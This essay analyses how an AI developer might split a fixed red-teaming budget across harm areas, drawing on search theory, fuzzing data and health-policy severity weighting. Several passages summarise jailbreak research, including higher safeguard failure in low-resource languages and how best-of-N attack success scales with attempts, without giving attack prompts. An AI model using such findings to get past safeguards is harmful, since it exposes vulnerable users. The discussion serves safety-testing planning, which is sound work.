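Less is known about speakers of small languages, although more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use sets of test prompts. It notes that most such sets are in English and that institutions in richer countries made nearly all of them. Dialect can matter even within English. In a study the paper cites, language models matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English.

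*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in those with a lot, even when the user wasn't trying to get around the safeguards. Those models are long out of date, so the factor of three is no basis for a budget today.

Later exercises have covered more languages and checked more of the results by hand. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had participants from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in four models, in English and in their own languages. In 2025, Singapore also led a joint test by government AI safety institutes of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judges that scored the answers both varied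 with the language and the kind of harm. An unreliable judge is a particular problem for area C. If it misses half of the harmful answers in a small language, the failure rate looks half as high as it is, and the developer sees a reason to test that language less.

All ten of those languages have millions of speakers. For a language with 100,000 speakers, a developer will probably find no published failure rate and will have to measure one or guess. Using the English rate is also a guess, and evidence from the larger languages suggests it is more likely to be too low than too high.

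User counts can also mislead. If a chatbot works badly in a language, speakers of that language will use it less, and the group will look too small to be worth testing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found that adoption grew almost twice as fast in richer countries as in poorer ones, which widened the gap from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. A developer that allocates red-teaming hours according to current user numbers will favour the places where its product already works.

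### How severe is the harm?

Severity is the hardest of the four to measure, because the harm happens outside the conversation. A developer can ask experts to rate it, look up reported incidents or read court records.

Experts can rate any case, including ones that have never happened, but they disagree. OpenAI reports that when psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to people in serious distress, two experts agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the experts were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They were only making a yes-or-no judgement about a text. Estimating how much injury the text would cause is harder, and comparing that injury with a hospital's losses from a cyberattack is harder still. Health economists have spent decades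 on units for such comparisons, including the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), and even those remain open to dispute.

Incident databases record real events, so they can show a developer kinds of harm that its experts never thought of. They can't show how common those harms are. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports, so most cases are included only if a journalist thought them worth covering. Court records are the best source on how a particular failure leads to a particular harm, because they may include medical history and both sides' arguments about what caused the injury, as well as the conversations themselves. But lawyers take on the gravest cases with the clearest evidence, so an average severity drawn from court records would be far too high for a typical failure.

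Both sources also miss most of what happens. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports that seven lawsuits in 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm. That same year, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. We can't tell from these two numbers whether ChatGPT harmed many of those people or almost none.

Some injuries leave no trace outside the chat. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A company could in principle find such cases in its logs, but only if someone reads them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing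 messages it is supposed to review.

The undercount is worse for some populations than for others. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice injures 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 speakers of a small language. Half of the English speakers realise the chatbot was at fault, a fifth of those complain, and half of the complaints reach a journalist, a court or a database, which makes 50 recorded incidents. Among the speakers of the small language, a fifth realise the chatbot was at fault, one in twenty of those complain, because the complaint form is in English and no lawyer will take the case, and a tenth of the complaints are recorded, which makes one incident. These rates are invented but plausible, and they show how smaller differences at each step can multiply into a fiftyfold difference in recorded incidents for the same number of injuries.

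Developers can correct for some of this by looking for harm instead of waiting for complaints, for example by having fluent speakers review the same number of randomly chosen conversations in each language. Governments can also help, because a subpoena can cover the records of people who never sued. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 in an investigation of user safety, though these subpoenas will mostly cover residents of those states.

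### Catastrophes that have not happened

For a rare catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, there may be no incidents to count, and their absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If such attacks happened at random at a steady rate, three years without one would rule out only rates above about one a year, with 95 per cent confidence. The actual rate also changes as models become more capable and attackers learn.

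The usual workaround is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Someone has to attempt the attack, the model has to give real help, the attack has to work, and the defenders have to fail to contain it. Red teaming can measure the second step fairly well but provides little evidence about the others. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine when the errors are independent, and it could be wrong by a factor of 81 when they all point the same way.

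Suppose the 400 units in area D, help with cyberattacks, come from a single disaster that would do 400,000 units of harm and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected harm would be 4,000 units, far more than in the other three areas combined, while at one in ten thousand it would be 40, less than in any of them. Sensible experts could disagree by that much, and no affordable amount of testing would settle the disagreement. A developer should therefore treat the 400 as a judgement and show how the budget split changes across that range. The health figure in area A is more reliable because the developer can check it against thousands of ordinary conversations.

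### A tenfold error in the example

The 50 units of harm for area C, speakers of a small language, could come from 100,000 people who each ask five risky questions a year, a failure rate of one in a thousand, and 0.1 units of harm per failure. Suppose the developer took that failure rate from its English tests, and the true rate is one in a hundred. The harm is then 500 units, which moves area C from the smallest area to the largest, ahead of health questions and cyberattacks at 400 each. Any error of more than eightfold would have put it first.

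The error also changes which split looks best. The table shows the recalculated harm that remains under each of the three splits of the thousand hours compared earlier.

| Total harm left per year | If area C starts at 50 | If area C starts at 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split (250 hours each) | 301 | 430 |
| Following pressure (A 100, B 400, C 0, D 500) | 353 | 803 |
| Milder version (A 200, B 400, C 0, D 400) | 278 | 728 |

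The milder version was the best of the three under the original estimate, but under the corrected one it leaves 69 per cent more harm than the equal split, because it gives no hours to the area that turned out to matter most. Without testing that area, the developer would also have no results from which to discover the mistake.

The developer could catch this mistake with a fairly small test. If the true failure rate is one in a hundred, 300 realistic conversations will produce at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. If it is one in a thousand, the chance of two or more failures is less than 4 per cent. So the developer could usually work out which rate is nearer the truth by having someone who speaks the language well read a few hundred conversations.

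## What does minimising expected harm recommend?

To minimise expected harm, a developer splits its hours so that the total across all test areas is as small as possible. A unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it, so each hour should go where it prevents the most harm. The case for this rule is that any other split of the same hours would leave people suffering more total harm than necessary. The rule is also impartial, because a woman who knew she would be one of the 301.1 million people in the example's four areas, but not which one, would choose this split if she wanted to minimise her own expected harm. She might still object that the rule lets many mild harms outweigh a few grave ones, an old dispute in health policy.

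### The condition for the best split

Suppose the last hour spent on teenagers in crisis prevents 0.3 units of harm a year, and one more hour on health questions would prevent 0.6. Moving the hour cuts total harm by about 0.3 units a year. The developer can keep moving hours until the marginal return, meaning the harm that one more hour would prevent, is equal in every area that gets hours. An area should get none if even its first hour would prevent less than that.

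In symbols, an area starts with H units of harm, and h hours of testing reduce this to He^(−kh), where k is the rate at which testing works there. So far k has been 0.005 in every area. The marginal return is the steepness of this curve, kHe^(−kh). Setting it equal to a common value m and solving for h gives

h = (1/k) × ln(kH/m)

as long as kH, the return on the first hour, is greater than m. Otherwise the area gets no hours. The developer then picks the value of m at which the hours add up to the budget.

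All this assumes diminishing returns. If each hour spent on an area achieved more than the one before, the split that equalises marginal returns could be the worst one.

The solution comes from wartime searches at sea. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) traces it to Bernard Koopman, who wrote up the US Navy's work in 1946. Koopman imagined a submarine or a downed pilot in one of two regions, with a known probability for each. A searcher who follows a random path of length L and sees a strip of width W will miss a target in a region of area A with probability e^(−WL/A), because part of each new pass covers water already searched. This is the same curve as in the example, and it gives the same kind of threshold, below which a region gets no search. Koopman also noticed that the best split of a large effort is the best split of part of it plus the best split of the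 rest, so the hours can be allocated one at a time.

### Solving the example

At the start, an hour on health questions (A) or cyberattacks (D) prevents 2 units of harm, since 0.005 × 400 = 2. An hour on teenagers in crisis (B) prevents 1 unit, and an hour on the small language (C) prevents 0.25. The first hours therefore go to A and D. After 139 hours on each, another hour on either prevents only 1 unit, the same as an hour on B. A, B and D then share the remaining hours (about 723) equally, at 241 each.

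| Test area | First hour prevents | Hours | Harm left per year | One more hour prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Everyday health questions | 2.00 | 380 | 60 | 0.30 |
| B. Teenagers in crisis | 1.00 | 241 | 60 | 0.30 |
| C. Speakers of a small language | 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 0.25 |
| D. Help with cyberattacks | 2.00 | 380 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1,000 (rounded) | 230 | |

The total falls to about 230 units, compared with 301 under the equal split and 278 under the milder of the two splits that followed public pressure. Area C gets no hours because its first hour would prevent 0.25 units, while the same hour would prevent 0.30 in any other area. It would get its first hour only if the budget exceeded about 1,109 hours.

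### Why the largest area need not get the most

The division of hours depends on how much harm testing can remove, which may differ greatly from how much harm there is. The next table shows the solution to the same example when only the rate at which testing reduces harm from cyberattacks is changed.

| Rate of progress on cyberattacks | A | B | C | D | Total harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
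| Four times as fast | 457 | 318 | 41 | 184 | 132 |
| As before | 380 | 241 | 0 | 380 | 230 |
| Ten times slower | 474 | 335 | 58 | 133 | 487 |
| Twenty times slower | 518 | 380 | 102 | 0 | 490 |

Area D, one of the two largest areas, starts with 400 units of harm in every row. If testing works very well there, the area needs few hours because the job is soon done. If testing hardly works, the area gets no hours because they are better spent elsewhere. The money might then go into something other than red teaming, such as monitoring accounts for misuse.

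The return on a bigger testing budget differs between areas. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on two sets of security tasks, one in attack and one in defence. Bigger budgets produced more successes on the attack tasks, though not evenly, and no meaningful improvement on the defence tasks. Returns can also differ between human and automated testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests that automated methods can free human testers for the areas where their time is most valuable. A developer that follows this advice should calculate the marginal return on expert hours separately, since an area with many failures may need few experts if a program can find most of the failures.

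More defects can be a reason to test an area less. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives an example with two modules of a program. If module 2 has 15 defects, the best plan starts with module 1 when module 1 has 24 defects, but with module 2 when module 1 has 25. Each remaining defect cuts a module's chance of working by a fixed proportion, so removing one of many barely helps.

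Developers can also go wrong by using average returns, which are easier to find than marginal ones. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) examines Anthropic's report that a thousand runs of its Mythos Preview model, costing under $20,000 in total, found several dozen software flaws. If that means 24 to 48 flaws, each cost between $417 and $833 to find on average, but the next one could cost much more.

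### How quickly do returns diminish?

The best evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with generated inputs until something breaks. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines will find the same flaws in half the time, but that each additional flaw takes exponentially more machines. If one more flaw takes twice the machines, five more take 32 times as many. They estimated the exponential growth by rescaling timings from ordinary runs, not by running thousands of machines, and assumed that the machines would share discoveries instantly, so the true number needed is probably higher. Later work cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) similarly found that the amount of code reached over seven days grew roughly as the logarithm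 of time.

Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a simple model. If a random test triggers a flaw with probability p, n tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly the exponential curve of the example. But a program contains many flaws with different values of p. Testing finds the common ones early and takes longer and longer to find the rest, so the combined curve has a longer tail than that of any single common flaw.

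AI systems that look for flaws show the same drop. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), models searched 12 parts of Windows for bugs. One model, Grok, found 18 bugs with its first million tokens of output per part, 6 with the next million and 1 with the million after that. The average is more than 8 bugs per million, so a team that used it to predict the next million would probably expect far too many. The counts are small, though, and come from a single model.

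*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that try each harmful request on a language model N times. The share of requests that fail on all N tries falls roughly as N^(−α), where α is often below 1. This power law arises for the same reason as in fuzzing, which is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. With α at 0.4, a value the paper uses in a simulation, each halving of that share takes 5.7 times as many attempts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), automated attacks on recent Claude models also tended to succeed early or not at all.

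The shape of the curve affects who gets hours. Suppose that remaining harm in every area falls as (1 + h)^(−0.4) instead of exponentially. This is only a rough translation of the result from Feng and colleagues, who counted successful attacks, because harm falls only if someone fixes the weaknesses those attacks reveal. Under this curve, the best split gives 353 hours each to A and D, 215 to B and 79 to C. The small language gets hours because the first few hours in any area reduce harm so much. The earlier solution gave it none partly because of the exponential curve, which was chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

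Flaw counts may also overstate how fast the returns diminish, at least for accidental harm. A failure that testers rarely meet is usually one that ordinary users rarely meet too, so leaving it in place does less harm unless an attacker is looking for it. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) measure something closer to what users experience, the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They prove that under mild conditions this probability never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. On real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability was below 10 per cent. A version that used an AI judge with spot-checked verdicts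 needed only 896 reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions.

### Fixes that remove a whole class, and findings nobody fixes

One repair sometimes removes a great deal of harm, which a smooth curve misses because it shows each hour removing a little. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a small number of recurring patterns accounts for most language-model failures. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that in software, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole category of bug for good. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models against attacks found by an automated red-teamer, with the aim that they resist new attacks as well as the ones in the training data. The paper also warns that a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn to resist those and remain open to others. A developer can't assume that it has fixed a class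 of failures until it has tested variants.

If large repairs arrive at random, the curve can still be smooth on average, and the rule works as before. The rule fails when a repair needs a minimum number of hours. Suppose a filter for the small language takes 40 hours to build and check. It removes 80 per cent of the harm there, but fewer than 40 hours achieve nothing. A developer that considered only the first hour's return would never start, because that hour prevents no harm. But the full 40 hours would prevent 40 units of harm, or 1 unit an hour, more than three times the return anywhere else. If the developer builds the filter and divides the other 960 hours among A, B and D as before, total harm falls from 230 units to 202. When work comes in blocks like this, the developer has to compare the returns on whole blocks.

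The opposite problem is that some findings are never fixed. If the developer fixes only half of what its testers find on cyberattacks, however many hours they spend, testing can remove at most 200 of the 400 units. The first hour is then worth 1 unit instead of 2, and the best split moves 95 hours from D to the other areas. People in software security have much more experience with such backlogs. *After Cheap Discovery* also cites two doubts that Eric Rescorla raised in 2004 about the value of finding security holes. If a program is full of bugs, removing one hardly changes how many are left, and if someone else would have found the bug anyway, finding it achieves less than it seems to. Both doubts are reasons to lower the marginal return in some areas, but the developer should still compare areas.

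### False precision

A split of 380, 241, 0 and 380 hours looks far more exact than the estimates behind it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, divides 500 billion dollars of yearly cybercrime losses among ten types of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success. It assigns phishing 80 million attempts, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of 10,000 dollars per success, for a total of 80 billion dollars. The paper warns that these values are illustrative and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks.

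Moderate errors in estimating harm matter little, because the formula takes the logarithm of the harm. If the developer thinks the harm from health questions is 800 units when it is really 400, it moves 92 extra hours to area A, and the total harm left rises only from 230 to 239. A tenfold overestimate gives area A 687 hours and raises the total to 321, which is worse than if the developer had made no estimates and divided the hours equally. Underestimating can be worse still. If the harm in area C is really 500 units, as in the earlier case of the English failure rate, giving it no hours leaves 680 units in total, when the best split would have left 408.

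Tenfold errors are plausible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 900 test prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and their forecasts of misuse risk came within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. They also tested something close to the rule itself. With a fixed computing budget, they used forecasts to choose whether to generate attacks with a model that needed less compute or one that needed more. The forecasts picked the better model in 63 per cent of 223 settings, a modest gain over the 54 per cent achieved by always making the more common choice. They were right more often, 79 per cent of the time, in settings where the choice made a large difference.

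People who avoid rough numbers usually weigh the same things without writing them down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's safety framework implicitly prioritised severe harms over probable ones, with no sign that the developer had scored severity or probability. Outsiders can't correct a judgement like that, but they can rerun the example with a different figure. The objection justifies rounding the hours and distrusting a zero, but not giving up estimating.

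### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the 400 units in area D come from a single possible disaster of 400,000 units, as supposed earlier, the best way to split the budget depends heavily on how likely that disaster is, which is disputed.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm in D | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 504 | 365 | 88 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 380 | 241 | 0 | 380 |
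| 1 in 100 | 4,000 | 226 | 87 | 0 | 687 |

Raising the disputed estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases area D's allocation from 43 hours to 687. If the developer plans for 1 in 1,000 and the truth is 1 in 100, it leaves 332 more units of harm than it needed to, while the opposite mistake leaves only 91 more. A developer that is unsure will therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

When the stakes are large enough, the catastrophe gets the whole budget. In the example, any new area with more than about 59,400 units of expected harm would get all 1,000 hours. A one in a million chance of a disaster that does 100 billion units of harm would be enough, and nobody could check whether the chance was really one in a million or one in a billion. Philosophers have discussed the same problem with much larger numbers. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a calculation by Nick Bostrom, which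 assumes that the future might hold 10^52 lives. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth many times as much as saving a billion people.

Defenders of the rule can answer that a vast harm should get hours only if testing reduces it. If testing works a thousand times more slowly on the one-in-a-million disaster than on the other areas, the disaster gets about 306 hours instead of the whole budget. For many remote catastrophes, nobody knows how an hour of red teaming would change the odds, and an honest estimate of the marginal return would be very low. This reduces the hours they get, but multiplying the imagined harm by another thousand can undo the reduction.

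Another reply is to combine the estimates differently. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), which is about choosing between moral theories, describes fanaticism as too much sensitivity to the stakes and too little to how likely a view is to be right. It shows that averaging across theories is open to fanaticism, taking the median avoids it, and using a trimmed average, which leaves out the extremes, partly avoids it. We can apply the same idea to experts. If nine of ten say 1 in 10,000 and the tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100 and area D gets about 687 hours. With the median, it gets 43. But the tenth expert may be the only one who has understood the attack, and the median would be the same even if she had said that the disaster was certain.

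*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a weaker test called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if its chance of causing at least a given amount of harm is never greater, whatever the amount, and is smaller for some amount. The paper argues that under plausible conditions this test agrees with most everyday uses of expected value, without the same problems with tiny probabilities. For a testing budget, it would often permit several splits and leave the developer to choose among them.

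None of these replies fully solves the problem, which is most serious for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand. It is milder for a cyberattack on hospitals, where people disagree about the probability by a factor of ten either way.

### Small groups that are costly to test

Speakers of the small language get no hours partly because there are so few of them. They fall further behind if the team has to find fluent reviewers and works half as fast as elsewhere. The first hour in area C then prevents only 0.125 units of harm, and the area gets no hours unless the budget exceeds 1,525 hours. Language, poverty and distance from the developer's offices can all make a group slower to test, so the same people may lose out in every budget.

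Moving 50 hours of red-teaming to area C would take them from the other three areas. This would prevent about 11 units of harm in area C but allow about 16 more in the others, some of it to teenagers in crisis.

This reply depends on the estimate of 50 units. If the true figure were just over 60, the area would qualify for its first hour. The rule therefore supports spending a few hours on the kind of small check described earlier. Testers can do this without distorting their overall figures, because Li and colleagues' method lets them oversample a little-tested category as long as they know by how much.

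If the check confirms the 50 units, the rule still gives the area no more hours. Speakers of the small language would still bear 500 units of harm per million people, while adults with health questions would bear 0.6.

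## How has health policy weighed many mild harms against a few grave ones?

A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between relieving thousands of people's hay fever and keeping one person alive. To compare the two, economists use a common unit, usually a year of healthy life. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts healthy years lost:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

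The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives for 10 years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 30 years early loses 32 DALYs, 2 from the condition and 30 from the early death. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) instead counts healthy years gained.

A treatment's cost per healthy year is its cost divided by the healthy years it adds. A service that wants the most health for its money funds the treatments with the lowest cost per healthy year first and continues until the money runs out. This is the rule of minimising expected harm, with money in place of hours. The cost per healthy year corresponds to the inverse of the marginal return. If one more hour of testing prevents 0.5 units of harm, preventing one unit takes two hours. Hadorn, a physician who studied priority setting, quotes the standard claim that this procedure yields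 the greatest expected health benefit for the budget.

### Oregon's first list

Oregon tried the procedure on a whole health programme. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, covered only Oregonians below 58 per cent of the federal poverty line. The state wanted to cover everyone below the line and pay for this by funding fewer kinds of treatment. A commission sponsored eleven public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey, according to *Priority setting in health care*. Coffman (2007) writes in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the commission found no precedent anywhere in the world, so it started from scratch, matching each condition with a treatment and ranking the pairs by cost and benefit.

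The 1990 ranking put some minor treatments above life-saving ones. In a 1991 article, Hadorn gave the figures behind one such case. Capping an exposed tooth cost about $38, and the commission expected it to improve the patient's quality of life by 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, cost about $4,000, and the expected improvement was 0.71 for 48 years. Both treatments cost slightly under $120 per healthy year, and the commission ranked the tooth capping one place above the surgery. CancerNetwork reports that the commission's chairman later called the first list "disastrous" and recalled that the computer had made nappy rash a top health concern. The commission abandoned the method after a public outcry.

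The calculation is defensible, because Oregon could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and those small improvements add up to roughly as many healthy years as the operation saves. Hadorn argued that the public objected to adding up benefits in this way because people feel a duty to rescue an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever else the money could buy. The ethicist Albert Jonsen had named this the "rule of rescue" in 1986. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his worry that the duty becomes "a compulsion, more instinctive than rational".

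Bad data may explain part of the failure. The chairman admitted that most of the cost-effectiveness figures the commission needed did not exist. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with published estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, so it was hardly a cost-effectiveness ranking. The correlation was higher, at +0.39, for the 1991 list, which the commission drew up after dropping the formula. Oregon's experience is therefore weaker evidence against cost-effectiveness than its fame suggests. Better data would not have removed the problem of the tooth, though, because even an accurate ranking can place a cheap treatment with a slight benefit next to an expensive rescue.

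For its second attempt, the commission sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories first. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery went at the top, and those that barely improve quality of life at the bottom. Cost no longer directly affected the ranking. This kept appendectomies from ranking below dental work, but a ranking by category can also put a very expensive lifesaving treatment ahead of a cheap one that would spare thousands of people years of pain.

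### Should the numbers count?

Philosophers had been arguing about whether harms to different people can be added together since 1977, when John Taurek published *Should the Numbers Count?* He considered a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek saw no duty to save the five. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths and that each of the six stands to lose as much as any other, so he would toss a coin. Few people agree with him, but anyone who disagrees has to explain why five deaths are worse than one without also accepting that enough headaches are worse than a death.

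T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has the best-known case of the second kind. Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, is receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that they must do so however many people are watching. He argues that we should justify a choice to each person separately, and that no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. Under a rule that adds up harm, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's pain.

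Many people would save a large number of people from being bedridden for life before saving one person from death, but would save that one person before saving any number of people from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgements with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. The more a person stands to lose, the stronger their claim to help. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and the right choice satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count.

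Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes testing whether a claim is strong enough to count by asking whether we could sympathise with its holder if she put avoiding her own harm ahead of a stranger's greater need. We could if she faced paralysis and the stranger faced death, but not if she faced only a headache.

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) explores a problem that arises for the principle when one group contains both grave and slight claims. Suppose a life counts for 1,000, a hand for 50 and a finger for 1, and that claims to save fingers are strong enough to count against hands but not against lives. If we can save either 40,000 people's fingers or 500 people's hands, we should save the fingers, which total 40,000 against 25,000. But suppose the first group also includes one dying person. If every claim must be strong enough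 to count against the strongest claim in either group, the fingers no longer count, and the first group totals only 1,000 against 25,000. We would then save the hands instead, because saving the first group would now also save a life.

One reply, which Van Gils develops in a thesis, is to match claims in sequence. We start with the strongest claim and cancel it against enough relevant claims on the other side to balance it. The life cancels 20 hands. That leaves 480 hands, worth 24,000 fingers, against 40,000 fingers, so the first group wins again. This removes the absurd result but raises other questions, such as which claims to cancel first and what to do with a claim that only partly balances another.

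Test areas mix mild and grave harms in the same way. Most bad answers to everyday health questions (area A) may cause an afternoon's discomfort, while a few lead to a fatal overdose. In the example, area A has 4 units of harm per million people, which is consistent with 400,000 minor errors of 0.001 units each or with 40 deaths of 10 units each. The principle would treat these two cases very differently if it were applied to the injuries people end up with, but both would look tiny if it were applied to the risks people face beforehand. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. A developer that wants to use the principle therefore needs to know how severity varies within an area, as well as the total harm.

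Suppose the harms in area A are all trifling, and each dangerous answer to a teenager in crisis (B) or a speaker of the small language (C) does 0.1 units of harm, a hundred times as much as a harm in A. If harms a hundred times smaller don't count, but the harms from cyberattacks (D) do, area A gets nothing and B, C and D get 380, 102 and 518 hours. This leaves 490 units of harm, compared with a minimum of 230. If harms as small as those in A do count, the best split doesn't change. Moving 380 hours into or out of area A is a lot to rest on a single yes-or-no judgement of relevance, based on whether we could sympathise with someone.

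### Severity weights in England

Health agencies have mostly avoided such a cut-off and used multipliers instead. The best-documented example comes from NICE, the body that decides which new treatments England's National Health Service (NHS) should fund. It normally counts all QALYs equally, but multiplies those gained by people with severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. It measures severity by the future health that patients lose under current care:

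absolute shortfall = N − P

proportional shortfall = (N − P) / N

N is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, and P is the number that the patients can expect. NICE applies whichever measure gives the higher weight.

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
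| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

*Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of patients aged 20 who would otherwise live to 80 in full health, but whose condition halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, so the absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.583. Without discounting, they would qualify for a weight of 1.7, but NICE discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to 13 or 14 QALYs and the weight to 1.2.

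The weights in effect raise the limit on what the NHS can pay per QALY. *NICE's new methods* explains that under the old ceiling of £30,000, the NHS could pay up to £36,000 for moderately severe conditions and £51,000 for very severe ones. In 2026 the government raised the standard range to between £25,000 and £35,000, which takes the upper limits to £42,000 and £59,500. The weights and cut-offs have not changed since NICE introduced them in 2022. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) recommended keeping them, and Wailoo's guide, updated in September 2026, still lists the same figures. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) describes a large survey of public preferences that could inform new weights, with a final report due by the end of 2027.

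NICE also shows how much health other patients lose when a weight leads it to fund a drug. Suppose a drug adds one QALY for an extra £42,000. If the NHS could have bought a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, that money would have bought 1.68 QALYs, so funding the drug causes a net loss of 0.68 QALYs. With a weight of 1.7, the drug's one QALY counts as 1.7, which gives a net gain of 0.02. NICE asks for the net figure with and without the weight, and may recommend the drug even though the unweighted figure is negative.

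The weight of 1.7 reflects political pressure at least as much as it measures what severity is worth. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* recounts how NICE's refusal to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin in 2005 met public opposition, and local health authorities gave way under pressure. In 2009 NICE introduced a premium for treatments that extend the lives of people close to death, equivalent to a weight of about 1.7. NICE replaced that premium with the severity weights in 2022, and designed them so that other patients would lose no more than they had under the premium.

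When asked directly, people tend to want severity to carry more weight. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* analysed 990 people's answers and found that concern for severity begins at much smaller health losses than NICE's cut-offs. The value people put on a healthy year stopped rising once patients had lost about 65 per cent of their future health, but NICE's proportional measure still gives no extra weight at that level.

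### Norway, the WHO and the distribution of health

Norway measures severity by absolute shortfall, the number of healthy years a patient will lose, and the choice of measure affects who gets priority. England gives a weight of 1.7 to an 80-year-old who will lose 4.8 of her 5 remaining healthy years, because her proportional shortfall is 0.96. It gives a weight of 1.2 to a 20-year-old who will lose 17 of 25, although the younger patient's absolute shortfall is more than three times as large.

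An earlier Norwegian committee aimed for "the greatest number of healthy life years for all, fairly distributed", in the words of *A new proposal for priority setting in Norway*, and proposed also counting the health that patients had already lost. The Norwegian government's summary of a later report defines this measure, absolute shortfall from birth, as the healthy years lost to the illness plus those lost earlier in life. A 40-year-old who has lived at half quality since birth and will now lose 10 more healthy years has a shortfall of 30 by this measure, but only 10 if past losses are excluded. The later working group, led by the economist Jon Magnussen, preferred to count only future losses. Between 2014 and 2019, Norway appraised 188 drugs using absolute shortfall alongside cost-effectiveness and covered 138 of them, according to *Appraising Drugs Based on Cost-effectiveness and Severity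 of Disease*.

The World Health Organization's 2014 guidance, *Making fair choices on the path to universal health coverage*, advises countries to sort services into priority classes by cost-effectiveness, priority to the worse off and protection from ruinous bills. It sets no multiplier, but tells countries to extend the high-priority services to everyone before they expand the rest. In red teaming, this would mean basic checks for every population before refinements for any of them. That gives a developer an order of work but not the number of hours to spend on a basic check.

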